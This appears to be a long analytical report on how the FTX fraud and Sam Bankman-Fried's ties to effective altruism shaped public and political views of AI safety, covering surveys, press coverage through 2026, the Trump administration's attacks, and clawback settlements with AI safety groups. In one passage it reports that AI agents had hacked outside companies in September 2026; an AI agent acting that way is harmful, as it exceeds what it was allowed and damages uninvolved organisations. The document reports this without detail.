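| AI safety | 6.00 | – |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

AI safety was also near the top when people chose what they would like to learn more about, and longtermism was again last. This wasn't obvious in advance, since people betting on the results in a prediction market set up by Rethink Priorities gave a 72% chance that effective giving would be more popular than AI safety.

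Ratings of AI safety and longtermism differed by 1.25 points, about as much as opinions of effective altruism differed between people who did and didn't know of FTX. These figures come from different countries and different questions, so they are only loosely comparable. But they make it plausible that presenting AI risk as part of longtermism put readers off as much as the connection to a fraud did. The studies didn't test this, because no participants rated AI safety after reading that it followed from longtermism.

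There are other reasons for caution. People who rate several ideas in a row tend to compare them, which can make their ratings differ more than if they saw each idea alone. Respondents can also say they like an idea without doing anything to support it. Rethink Priorities called the results initial and warned against relying on them too heavily. Open Philanthropy, a major donor to AI safety, provided part of the funding, though it joined after seeing the project on a public crowdfunding site.

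### How an experiment could isolate FTX

A randomised experiment could measure what surveys of the general public can't. Several thousand adults who know little about Bankman-Fried's giving would read the same short article on why some researchers fear AI, in one of four versions:

- The article doesn't mention who pays for the research.
- The article adds that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, pays for some of it.
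- The article adds that Bankman-Fried paid for some of it before a jury convicted him of fraud.
- The article doesn't mention a donor, but readers also get a separate report of the FTX fraud that makes no connection to AI.

Everyone would then answer questions about extinction risk, AI regulation, their trust in AI safety researchers and their opinion of effective altruism. Comparing readers who saw Bankman-Fried's name with those who saw Moskovitz's would separate the effect of the fraud from a general suspicion of causes that rich people support. The separate report would show whether the connection matters or whether reading about a fraud makes people more negative about whatever comes next.

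The researchers could also describe the danger as a threat to future generations for half of each group and as a threat to people alive today for the other half. This would test whether longtermism makes the association with FTX more damaging. They would need about 1,600 people for each version to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation. They could also ask the same questions a month later to see whether the effect lasts, which matters because most Americans soon forgot about FTX.

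The experiment would measure the effect per reader. Multiplying it by the number of people who learned of the connection would give a better estimate of the total effect than the 0.02 points above, although that number would still be a guess. The experiment also couldn't recreate November 2022. People now have years of experience with chatbots and have heard the heads of AI companies describe the danger, so one sentence about a donor would probably affect them less than it affected someone reading about AI safety for the first time.

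## How was the FTX link used once AI risk became major news?

By the spring of 2023, reporters no longer needed Bankman-Fried as a reason to write about AI risk, because millions of people were using ChatGPT and well-known scientists and executives were signing public warnings. Some writers still named him as a funder, which readers could check. Others used him to question the motives of people who warned about AI, and a few treated his belief in the danger as a reason to dismiss it. Often writers mentioned him only to remind readers where they had heard of effective altruism. Most mentions in 2023 were brief, and many critics of the movement named other rich men instead. Conservative commentators made the harshest use of the link in September 2026, when they cited FTX's investment in Anthropic to discredit calls for slower AI development.

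An early example is *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022), a Wired essay by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. She noted that effective altruism was under scrutiny because of Bankman-Fried and complained that journalists had written less about its influence on AI. She argued that the movement was driving the research agenda and creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. The scandal made her essay timely, but her argument did not depend on FTX's collapse.

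### The open letters of 2023

On 13 March 2023, nine days before the Future of Life Institute's letter, Bloomberg Businessweek published Huet (2023), *Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE*, a feature on the people who fear AI. The summary under the headline calls effective altruism "a punchline" since Bankman-Fried's "implosion" and previews a wider web of funding, zealotry and alleged abuse. The article then begins with a woman who at 14 discovered fan fiction that recasts Harry Potter as a strict empiricist. Bankman-Fried's familiar name serves to introduce a lesser-known subculture, though the abuse allegations would be just as serious if he had never funded anyone.

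Writers covering the letter could bring up Bankman-Fried, but they could easily leave him out. VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* mentioned him in its third paragraph, only to make longtermists' motives look suspect. It described longtermism as "a kind of secular religion" that the technology elite likes because it encourages people to seek massive wealth, and named the "disgraced FTX CEO" as a notable recent adherent. It didn't claim that he had funded the letter or the institute behind it. The donor it identified was Musk, who gave the institute $10 million in 2015.

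The rest of the article doesn't rely on him, and its objections to the letter would be just as strong without the sentence about FTX. The linguist Emily Bender, whose research the letter cites, objected that her paper was about harms such as the concentration of power, not about AI being "too powerful". Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, called the letter misdirection. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepted that the long-term concerns were valid, but thought people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms.

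Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* made a harsher case against longtermism and never mentioned FTX. It reported critics' claim that the philosophy has roots in eugenics, and named Musk and the investor Peter Thiel as its champions. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, said in an interview for the article that longtermists had promoted artificial general intelligence as humanity's saviour, billionaires had believed them, and companies had started building it. Torres said the same people were now frightened by the speed of progress. Alameda's $500 million investment in Anthropic would have been a good example, but the article didn't mention it.

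Musk was the obvious wealthy backer to name because he had both signed the letter and funded the institute that wrote it. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, at about €3.5 million. The Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, also described the institute as Musk-funded. Other critics did not discuss funding. The Conversation's *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future* objected to the letter's assumption that AI systems are becoming "powerful digital minds", and called this a longtermist interpretation.

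The extinction statement in May was a better occasion to mention FTX as a funder, because the Center for AI Safety, which published it, had received FTX money. Few reporters could have known this, since the grant became news only in the autumn. They also had a more famous name to use, that of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Meyer (2023) put him in the headline, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, and introduced the statement by comparing it with the March letter. Altman gave sceptics a different motive to question, because he was selling the technology he warned about.

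### Billionaires in Washington

From the summer of 2023, reporters took more interest in who funded work on AI risk and AI policy. In July, The Washington Post described a "billionaire-backed" movement that was recruiting students at elite universities such as Stanford. In September, Politico reported on the movement's influence over the British government's AI plans, and in October it used "billionaire-backed" in a headline about AI advisers in Washington. The phrase casts doubt on the advisers' motives by pointing to their funding, even if none of the billionaires is a criminal.

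*“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a post on the finance and politics blog Naked Capitalism, summarised the October report and complained that it had received too little attention. The blog called most of the key players "Flexians", people who hold several positions at once and have links to several influence groups. In the headline, it accused the network of seeking policies that favour Silicon Valley.

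FTX fits this accusation badly because by October 2023 Bankman-Fried was on trial and had no money to pay anyone to advise Congress. A reporter investigating current influence had to look mainly at donors who still had money. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article on the same quarrel, described "a small army" of effective altruists in the capital backed by "tech billionaires", and quoted some observers' view that the movement had become a cult. The word "cult" was common again in the attacks of 2026.

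In November 2023, about two weeks after Bankman-Fried's conviction, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Some of the directors had ties to effective altruism, so the movement was in the news again for an apparent misjudgement. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the technology critic Molly White wrote that people outside Silicon Valley began to hear of effective altruism as Bankman-Fried rose and fell, and that the OpenAI crisis then popularised "effective accelerationism", a rival movement that wants faster progress in AI. She thought both movements gave "a thin philosophical veneer" to the industry's usual impulses. Her account of how the movements became known is probably right for people who follow technology news, though surveys suggest that few others learned and remembered what effective altruism was at either point.

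### California's bill and the attacks on Anthropic

The argument moved to legislation in 2024. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and some opponents called it an effective altruist project.

These opponents could point to a real FTX connection, because the centre had taken FTX money only two years earlier. That gave legislators a reasonable ground to ask who was behind the bill, but it wasn't evidence of whether the bill would prevent disasters or how much it would cost small companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 on grounds unrelated to FTX, saying that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

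In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear as part of a strategy of "regulatory capture", which means shaping regulation for a company's own benefit. Anthropic's business interests are enough to support this accusation about its motives, so the same accusation could be made just as well against a company with no ties to effective altruism.

Sacks also attacked a network he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Sacks included organisations linked to effective altruism and argued that their push for tougher regulation could make the United States less competitive. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks also included former Biden administration officials.

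### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, after AI agents had hacked outside companies. Trump responded on 14 September with a series of posts in which he called the fear of AI a hoax, like the Russia investigation and his impeachments, and named himself the "Hoax Buster". The same day he telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over". Basu reported all this without mentioning effective altruism or FTX. Trump's targets were company leaders, Democrats and experts.

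Defence officials made effective altruism a target of the campaign. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Mathur (2026) reports in *P(doom)* that on 16 September an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

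Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the US military. He was probably thinking of Anthropic. Earlier that year, the company had refused the Pentagon's demands to drop its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (Scharpf, 2026). This dispute had little to do with extinction, but the name of an unfamiliar philosophy was used for both.

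None of these slogans mentions FTX. The officials were accusing effective altruism of weakening the country, and a fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange does little to support that charge.

Bankman-Fried does appear in a memo that circulated in the White House the following week. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that an outside political adviser to Trump wrote it. The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". (Some effective altruists work on the welfare of farmed shrimp.) The adviser named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a builder of the network. The memo also mentions his sister Daniela, the company's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy that worked on AI safety.

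Curi and Caputo noted that the adviser mentioned Bankman-Fried without connecting him to any of the memo's other complaints, which include abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds. The adviser included him because readers will recognise and dislike him. The line about hypothetical people does more to discredit AI safety than the mention of Bankman-Fried does. It repeats a contrast from the 2022 explainers, although the executives Trump was arguing with were worried about the next few years.

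Like Trump's allies, a Democratic donor with an investment in an AI company was hostile to the movement. The donor told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous, and that their claims about AI safety were also wrong. The donor had money at stake, as Altman did when he gave his warnings in 2023.

### Fortune and the conservative press

Most Americans had never heard of effective altruism, so reporters responded to the Pentagon's slogan by writing explainers again. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, published in Fortune, Forlini (2026) attributed the campaign to officials' fears that regulation would let China catch up and that a slowdown would hurt the stock market, which AI companies had lifted. In this account, attacking effective altruism was a way to discredit public anxiety about AI "before it hardens into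 legislation".

Forlini also explained why the movement is an easy target. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 70% leaned left, 69% were men and 75% were white, with an average age of 32. Opponents can therefore present the fear of AI as a quirk of young, educated liberals, although people in both parties share it.

Forlini argues that the campaign seemed to be failing, because anti-AI sentiment had apparently grown since it began. She cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A single poll can't show a rise, and the campaign was only nine days old when her article appeared. The heads of AI companies also issued warnings during that period, which probably worried people more than the Pentagon's posts reassured them. Concern might have been even higher without the campaign. But the poll does show that the fear was common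 and extended beyond a small movement, despite the administration's efforts.

The conservative site HotAir made far more of the FTX link. In *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, Strom (2026) wrote that much of Anthropic's original funding came from a round that Bankman-Fried led, and that the groups now pushing for Amodei's vision of AI regulation had worked together through effective altruism. He concluded that they were "a clan" and that their independence was invented. He also reproduced a post in which the Innovation Council accused Amodei of copying Bankman-Fried's tactics to win a "regulatory monopoly".

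The claim about funding is accurate for 2022, but it is weak evidence of who influences Anthropic now, because FTX's bankruptcy estate has since sold its shares in the company. Forlini based the connection on the many effective altruists who work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That basis is more current, because employees can affect what these companies do today, while Sam Bankman-Fried is in prison and no longer has a stake in Anthropic.

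Strom's comparison of tactics is harder to dismiss. Bankman-Fried did lobby for cryptocurrency regulation while committing fraud, and he was a large donor to Democrats. Strom saw the same arguments in the AI companies' requests for rules, and it is sensible to be suspicious when a company asks the government to regulate its industry. But Strom explains the resemblance by saying it is "largely the same group of people". Those who called for a slowdown in September included Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who run competing AI companies, and effective altruism is unlikely to be the reason they all agreed.

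Strom granted that some of the fear was "certainly organic", but he also embedded a post from the British magazine spiked that goes beyond motives and denies the danger itself. The post calls superintelligent AI a myth promoted by a Silicon Valley "cult". It appeals partly to evidence, claiming that every story of AI going rogue is easy to disprove, but by calling the believers a cult, it also rejects the idea because of who holds it.

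Other conservative outlets put the same names together. *Effective altruism* (Carroll, 2026), in the Washington Examiner, introduced the movement as "the atheist religion of the global tech elite" and said it was wealthy and seeking influence over AI. The newspaper tagged the article with Anthropic and Sam Bankman-Fried. In December, Townhall published *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (Atwell, 2026), with keywords that include fraud, Bankman-Fried and Anthropic. HotAir and Townhall have the same publisher, so their articles are weaker evidence of a general conservative habit than articles from two unrelated sites would be.

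Fortune and these outlets agreed that effective altruism had influenced AI companies. Forlini treated the attack on the movement as a political tactic that needed explaining, while Strom and Carroll used the movement to explain fear of AI. Readers who accept their explanation have less reason to look at the incidents with AI agents that had prompted the warnings.

### A critique from the left

Torres (2026) published *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* on the day Strom's article appeared. The 7,200-word essay also uses Bankman-Fried, but to open a case against effective altruism, which Torres accuses of having "produced" him. MacAskill had lunch with Bankman-Fried in 2012 and persuaded him to earn to give. Bankman-Fried later worked at MacAskill's Centre for Effective Altruism before going into cryptocurrency. Torres also accuses MacAskill and others of telling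 the public that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, when he was flying on private jets and living in a $35 million penthouse.

The lunch is good evidence that effective altruism set Bankman-Fried on his career, as he said himself. It is weaker evidence that the movement caused the fraud, since many other people took the same advice and gave away money they earned honestly. The complaint about his lifestyle is more about whether the movement's leaders were careful with the truth, which matters if they ask the public to trust them about AI.

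Torres connected all this to Anthropic's approaching IPO. They described the company as "basically an EA organization" and expected the sale to bring the movement billions of dollars. Their essay uses FTX as a warning about what happened the last time effective altruists had a very rich patron. The comparison is fair regarding dependence on a few donors but less fair as a prediction of fraud, because Anthropic's shareholders would be giving away money from their own shares, while Bankman-Fried was spending his customers' deposits.

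Torres and Strom distrusted the same people for different reasons. Strom thought they were manufacturing fear of a technology that would turn out fine. Torres had argued since the pause letter that longtermists helped start the race to build it. A conservative critic can therefore use Alameda's $500 million to discredit the people who want AI to slow down, while on Torres's view it would show the movement paying to speed AI up.

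The New Republic, which had accused effective altruism of moral emptiness in 2022, returned to the movement in October 2026. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) opened with the collapse of FTX, but only to say that the movement had "briefly" faded from view afterward. The news it covered was the movement's quarrel with the White House. The magazine's complaint had hardly changed. The subheading says that Silicon Valley's elite adopted effective altruism to justify hoarding wealth.

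*Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy* (Johnson, 2026), a left-wing newsletter article, shows how completely AI had taken over the movement's image. It defines effective altruism as spending money on threats to the whole species, such as asteroids or rogue AI, "rather than on saving the lives of poor people". This is nearly the opposite of the truth for much of the movement's history, when global health received the most money. The 2022 explainers usually mentioned poverty before longtermism, so their readers at least learned that effective altruists paid for bednets.

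### "The Altruists" and its explainers

Netflix released *The Altruists*, an eight-part drama about FTX, on 19 November 2026. The Entertainment Factor's *THE ALTRUISTS Netflix Miniseries Trailer, Clip, Featurette, Images and Poster* (2026) reproduces the official synopsis, which describes "a toxic love story inspired by a real fraud" between young idealists who "tried to do good". The synopsis doesn't mention AI. In Time, Berman's *The Altruists Rewrites the FTX Collapse as an Implausible Dangerous Liaisons* (2026) complained that the series blames the company's ruin on a toxic romance.

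According to The Ringer's *The Philosophy of SBF* (2026), the Netflix series and a three-part Amazon documentary, *The Boy Who Stole Billions?*, both try to make sense of the fraud through effective altruism. Characters in the Netflix series say things like "Going all in every time is the mathematically optimal strategy." This exaggerates a view Bankman-Fried held. In April 2022 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that doing good has no diminishing returns, and that people who want to maximise their impact should therefore be "pretty aggressive".

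By that reasoning, a donor who values the second billion as much as the first should stake everything on a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling the money and a 49% chance of losing it all, because the average result is a gain of 2%. The donor should also accept the same bet every time it is offered. After ten rounds the average result is a gain of about 22%, but the donor has only about one chance in 840 of having any money left. Most people would stop well before then. The example shows viewers why a philosophy of maximising might appeal to a reckless trader, but it has nothing to do with why anyone fears AI.

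The Netflix series prompted a new round of explainers. Mental Floss' *What Is Effective Altruism?* (2026) opens with the question of how a philosophy of doing the most good could lead to prison for misappropriating billions of dollars. It then introduces the movement and Peter Singer's argument about helping the poor. In Italy, Zazoom's *Cos' è l' altruismo efficace* (2026) presents effective altruism as the philosophy central to the series. Like the explainers of November 2022, both articles introduce readers to the movement because of a fraud.

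Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on the day of the premiere. Scharpf, an economist who founded a company that makes affordable menstrual pads in Rwanda, based her Fortune commentary on the coincidence. She argued that Silicon Valley uses effective altruism for "moral laundering", and gave Bankman-Fried's fraud and Anthropic as examples. As evidence about Anthropic, she noted that its filing for the share sale has more than 90 pages on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while its co-founders promise to give away 80% of their wealth.

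Scharpf has identified a real tension, because a company that says its product might end the world needs a better defence than generosity. The FTX comparison adds little to this point, since Bankman-Fried hid what he was doing from his customers, whereas Anthropic put its warning in a document for investors. Her other complaint, that effective altruists took credit for methods development economists had already worked out, concerns charity in poor countries and does not depend on FTX or Anthropic.

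### From the fraud to AI, or from AI to the fraud?

In 2022, most explainers started with the missing money, then introduced effective altruism, and then turned to AI. By the autumn of 2026, this order had partly reversed.

| Article | Starting point | Order of ideas | What FTX does in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most explainers, November 2022 | The collapse of FTX | Fraud, movement, AI | Gives reporters a reason to explain the movement |
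| Scribner, September 2026 | Trump's quarrel with AI leaders | AI, movement, fraud | Supplies one line of history |
| Strom, September 2026 | Fear of AI | AI, movement, fraud | Discredits Anthropic and AI safety groups |
| Torres, September 2026 | Anthropic's share sale | AI company, movement, fraud | Opens the case against the movement |
| Mathur, October 2026 | A Pentagon-linked post | Politics, movement, fraud | Identifies a prominent supporter |
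| Gyauch-Lewis, October 2026 | The collapse of FTX | Fraud, movement, AI dispute | Recalls when the movement was last in the news |
| Mental Floss, November 2026 | The Netflix series | Fraud, movement | Poses the question to answer |
| Scharpf, December 2026 | Anthropic's listing and the Netflix series | AI company and fraud together | Serves as an example of moral laundering |

Articles about politics now mostly start from AI, and Forlini and Johnson also began with the administration's attack on people who fear it. Articles about the television series still start from the fraud. These texts are too few to show how common either starting point was, and anyone looking for uses of the FTX link will find articles that contain it. Basu's report on Trump's campaign covered the whole dispute without mentioning the link.

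Scribner's explainer for Axios shows how small FTX's part had become. He introduced effective altruism as a philosophy that had helped to shape and fund AI safety, then described its origins in malaria prevention and animal welfare. He gave Bankman-Fried one sentence, labelled "Flashback", which described him as the movement's standard bearer until his conviction damaged its reputation. His example of the movement's money in AI was the $30 million that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI in 2017. He didn't mention Alameda's investment in Anthropic, the company at the centre of the dispute.

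The political explainers also explained the danger itself better than most of those from 2022 did. Scribner wrote that groups linked to the movement fund research to keep people from losing control of AI. Forlini wrote that many effective altruists expect disaster unless someone finds a way to make advanced systems obey human instructions and respect human values. Both writers told readers what the supposed problem is, though each spent only a sentence or so on it. Forlini explained the fear without mentioning future generations, while Scribner still tied it to longtermism.

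The fraud can affect a reader's opinion of AI risk differently when coverage starts with AI. People who first heard of AI risk in 2022 as one of Bankman-Fried's beliefs had little else to judge it by. A reader in 2026 who learns that the heads of rival companies fear AI, and only then that a fraudster once led a movement with the same fear, can distrust the movement and still take the companies' warnings seriously. Strom tried to prevent this by treating the companies and the movement as one group. A Netflix viewer who looks up effective altruism after the last episode is more like a reader in November 2022, but has probably used a chatbot and heard its makers say that AI could be dangerous.

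## How did AI safety organisations respond to the association?

FTX's lawyers contacted organisations that had taken its money long before the White House took an interest in them. Several returned the money, and one of the largest recipients broke itself up. Some people and groups in AI safety later distanced themselves from effective altruism, but they had other reasons to do so by then and seldom cited FTX.

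### How a clawback works

When a company goes bankrupt, US law lets its estate take back some of the payments it made beforehand, which is called a clawback. Suppose a company owes $10 million and has $6 million left, so its creditors can expect 60 cents on the dollar. If it gives $1 million to a charity just before filing for bankruptcy, they will get only 50 cents. Even if the charity did nothing wrong, the estate may claw back the gift because the money would otherwise have gone to creditors.

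Within days of the bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who posts on the effective altruism forum as Molly, explained to worried grantees how the FTX estate could try to recover their grants, in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022). The estate could make a "preference claim" for payments from the last 90 days before the bankruptcy, or a "fraudulent conveyance claim" for payments from the last two years. The Future Fund was less than nine months old, so the two-year period covered every grant it had made. Molly thought the estate would find payments older than 90 days harder to recover and would mostly pursue large or irregular ones.

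The word "fraudulent" refers to the company that paid, not to the recipient. Under the U.S. Code's *Fraudulent transfers and obligations*, the estate can recover a payment that the company made to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. It can also recover a payment without proving intent if the company was insolvent and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. A reader who replied to Molly pointed out that this is a problem for charities, because their work may be valuable but doesn't put money back into the donor's accounts.

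The law makes an exception for some charitable gifts, provided the donor didn't intend to cheat creditors. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 548*, it covers gifts of up to 15% of the donor's gross annual income, and larger ones that fit the donor's usual practice. This protects a church whose member gives it a tenth of his salary and later goes bankrupt. But the gift must come from a "natural person", and FTX and Alameda were companies, so a charity that had taken money from them couldn't rely on the exception.

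The FTX estate set up a process for voluntary returns in December 2022. *Process for returning FTX funds announced* advised grantees who wanted to return money to get a written release from further claims first, because without one they might have to pay the same money twice.

### Who gave the money back

| Recipient | FTX money at issue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | $1.25 million | Returned by 2024, less expenses |
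| Effective Ventures | $26.8 million | Repaid under settlements announced in December 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million | The estate sought a subpoena in October 2023 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $5 million | The estate sued in May 2024 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | All it had received | Returned under a settlement |

ARC had the easiest decision. It thought the money belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors, and it could afford to return it because it hadn't spent most of the grant and had other supporters. It acknowledged that the decision was harder for groups that had already spent their grants. Open Philanthropy also gave ARC $1.25 million over two years, the same amount as the FTX grant, but described the money as general support and not as a replacement.

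ARC had said it might reconsider if customers unexpectedly got their money back. Many eventually did, in dollars, because the estate valued their holdings at November 2022 prices. But they had to wait until 2025 and missed the later rise in cryptocurrency prices. McGrath (2025) quoted a customers' representative who described two and a half years of "suicides, depression, divorces".

Effective Ventures repaid far more. It was the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, so it mattered to AI safety mainly as a source of recruits. *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* puts the total at $26,786,503, equal to everything the British and American charities of Effective Ventures received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4.3 million of this, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay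 millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024), so the American one paid about $22.5 million.

In *habryka's quick takes*, a forum user replying to habryka suggested why the American charity repaid the full amount instead of bargaining. The user thought the charity had probably concluded that it had no workable defence for the 2022 grants, and that repaying them could get the estate to drop its claims to donations from 2018 and 2019. The user also thought it plausible that the charity feared how a court fight would look. Effective Ventures gave no legal reason, but it assured donors that new donations would not go towards the settlement.

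Effective Ventures had also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz interviewed dozens of people, read tens of thousands of documents and messages, and found no sign that staff, project leaders or trustees had known of the criminal fraud. That finding did not settle whether leaders had ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried's character or business practices. Effective Ventures accepted that crime wasn't the only concern, but it didn't publish the details, so outsiders couldn't check how much its leaders had known.

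The same announcement said that Effective Ventures would turn its projects into independent organisations over the next year or two. This is the clearest case of an organisation changing because of FTX, since the announcement said that the events of 2022 had made the downsides of centralisation "much more salient". One downside is that if several projects share a legal entity, a claim against one can threaten the money of all the others.

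Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reported that the FTX estate had asked a court on 25 October 2023 to subpoena the Center for AI Safety for information about donations. The centre had received the money between May and September 2022 and had rejected an earlier request from the estate, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. The motion asked for contracts and payment records. It doesn't show that the centre had done anything improper or had to repay the money.

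Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs online forums and a conference venue for people who work on AI safety, faced the problem ARC had described. It said it had received about $4 million in FTX grants and spent almost all of it before the collapse. The Delaware Bankruptcy Court's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) records the estate's suit against Lightcone and the Center for Applied Rationality, the nonprofit that handled its finances. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* reported that the estate wanted $5 million it said had helped buy a former hotel in Berkeley. It also repeated the Guardian's report that supporters of eugenics and scientific racism had spoken at events there, so the clawback brought Lightcone more bad publicity than the fraud alone would have.

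BERI, which supports university research on existential risk, announced that it had returned all its FTX money. One reader commented that this was a good decision both ethically and strategically. Recipients with no connection to AI did the same. Stanford University promised to return its gifts "in their entirety" after the FTX estate sued Bankman-Fried's parents, who taught law there (Pollard and Randles, 2023).

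By the spring of 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them, according to the court-appointed examiner, Cleary (2024), in *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner*, as quoted by Molly in *FTX Examiner Report*. If that total includes Effective Ventures' settlement, that payment made up 38% of it. The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 donations and started with the largest, having decided that the smallest weren't worth the cost of recovering. But Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received letters demanding repayment.

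The legal danger also limited what people were willing to say. Molly asked readers to "assume that lawyers for the FTX Group will see your comments". Six months after the collapse, a reader of *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* complained that various leaders had stopped communicating, citing legal reasons. Caution was sensible for anyone who might be sued, but it meant that the people best placed to explain what had gone wrong said little while reporters were most interested.

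### Dropping the label

In November 2025 Open Philanthropy, the largest donor to AI safety, changed its name to Coefficient Giving. It said it wanted to work with more donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna, and that "co" stood for this collaboration and "efficient" for its aim of doing as much good as possible with the money. The old name didn't mention effective altruism, so dropping it did little to hide the connection. This makes it less likely that the change was a public relations response to FTX or to the political attacks on effective altruists.

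Anthropic's leaders have been more direct about the label. In March 2025 Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the terminology and thought the term a bit outdated. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy, so she knew the movement well. She could know it well without belonging to it, but her answer gave readers little idea of how close the ties were.

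She didn't mention FTX. She may have wanted to avoid the association, and Anthropic had an unusually good reason to, since Alameda had been one of its largest investors. But by then the company had also been marketing itself to businesses for two years, and those customers had seen directors with ties to effective altruism dismiss the head of OpenAI in November 2023. An AI company might want to distance itself from that episode even if Bankman-Fried had been honest.

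Some groups kept the effective altruism label, and the Centre for Effective Altruism still has it in its name. 80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well, which changed its priorities more than its philosophy.

The most pointed call for distance from effective altruists came from within AI safety. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists have become too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that "humanists" should take the lead instead. AI Frontiers published the essay on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, which had taken millions of dollars from FTX, launched the magazine in 2025.

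The magazine carries many points of view, and Williams doesn't speak for the centre. Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the centre, has made a related complaint in the same magazine. His *Suicidal Compassion* argues that utilitarians at AI companies, who want to maximise total happiness, might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs. Both writers think AI is dangerous, and they disagree with effective altruists about who should be trusted to deal with the danger. They would disagree even without FTX, because they object to the movement's influence and beliefs, whereas the 2022 scandal was about a donor who stole.

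### Scientists as messengers

In 2022 the public faces of AI safety were mostly a philosopher and a cryptocurrency billionaire. Computer scientists replaced them in 2023 by signing open letters. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared a Turing Award for the research behind modern AI, headed the list of signatories on the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Bengio had also signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause.

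The centre said it wanted to open up discussion and to make it widely known that a growing number of experts took the danger seriously. Hinton had left Google that month so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and scientists like him could explain why anyone should expect AI to be dangerous, which the 2022 explainers had neglected to do. Any campaign would have wanted him, so his place on the list doesn't show that the centre was responding to Bankman-Fried. The scandal may have made such scientists more useful to the campaign, because they gave reporters someone else to quote, but they would have been its best messengers anyway.

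### Testing which arguments work

By 2025 some campaigners doubted that they should lead with extinction, no matter who signed the warning. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) thought the extinction statement had attracted more attention than any other effort of its kind, but they found little evidence that such warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI. Few people searched online for "AI extinction" after the statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

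They tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The test worked like this:

1. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time.
2. They picked the most and the least compelling of the four.
3. They did this 15 times, so on average they saw each message a little over three times.
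4. The researchers worked out from these choices how strong each message was relative to the others, and weighted the results by age, sex, region, education and vote in 2024.

Forcing people to choose keeps them from calling every message important, a common problem with ratings. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk did worst overall, and was last or second to last in most groups. It came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the paper's summary slightly overstates the result by calling it the lowest theme "across all demographics".

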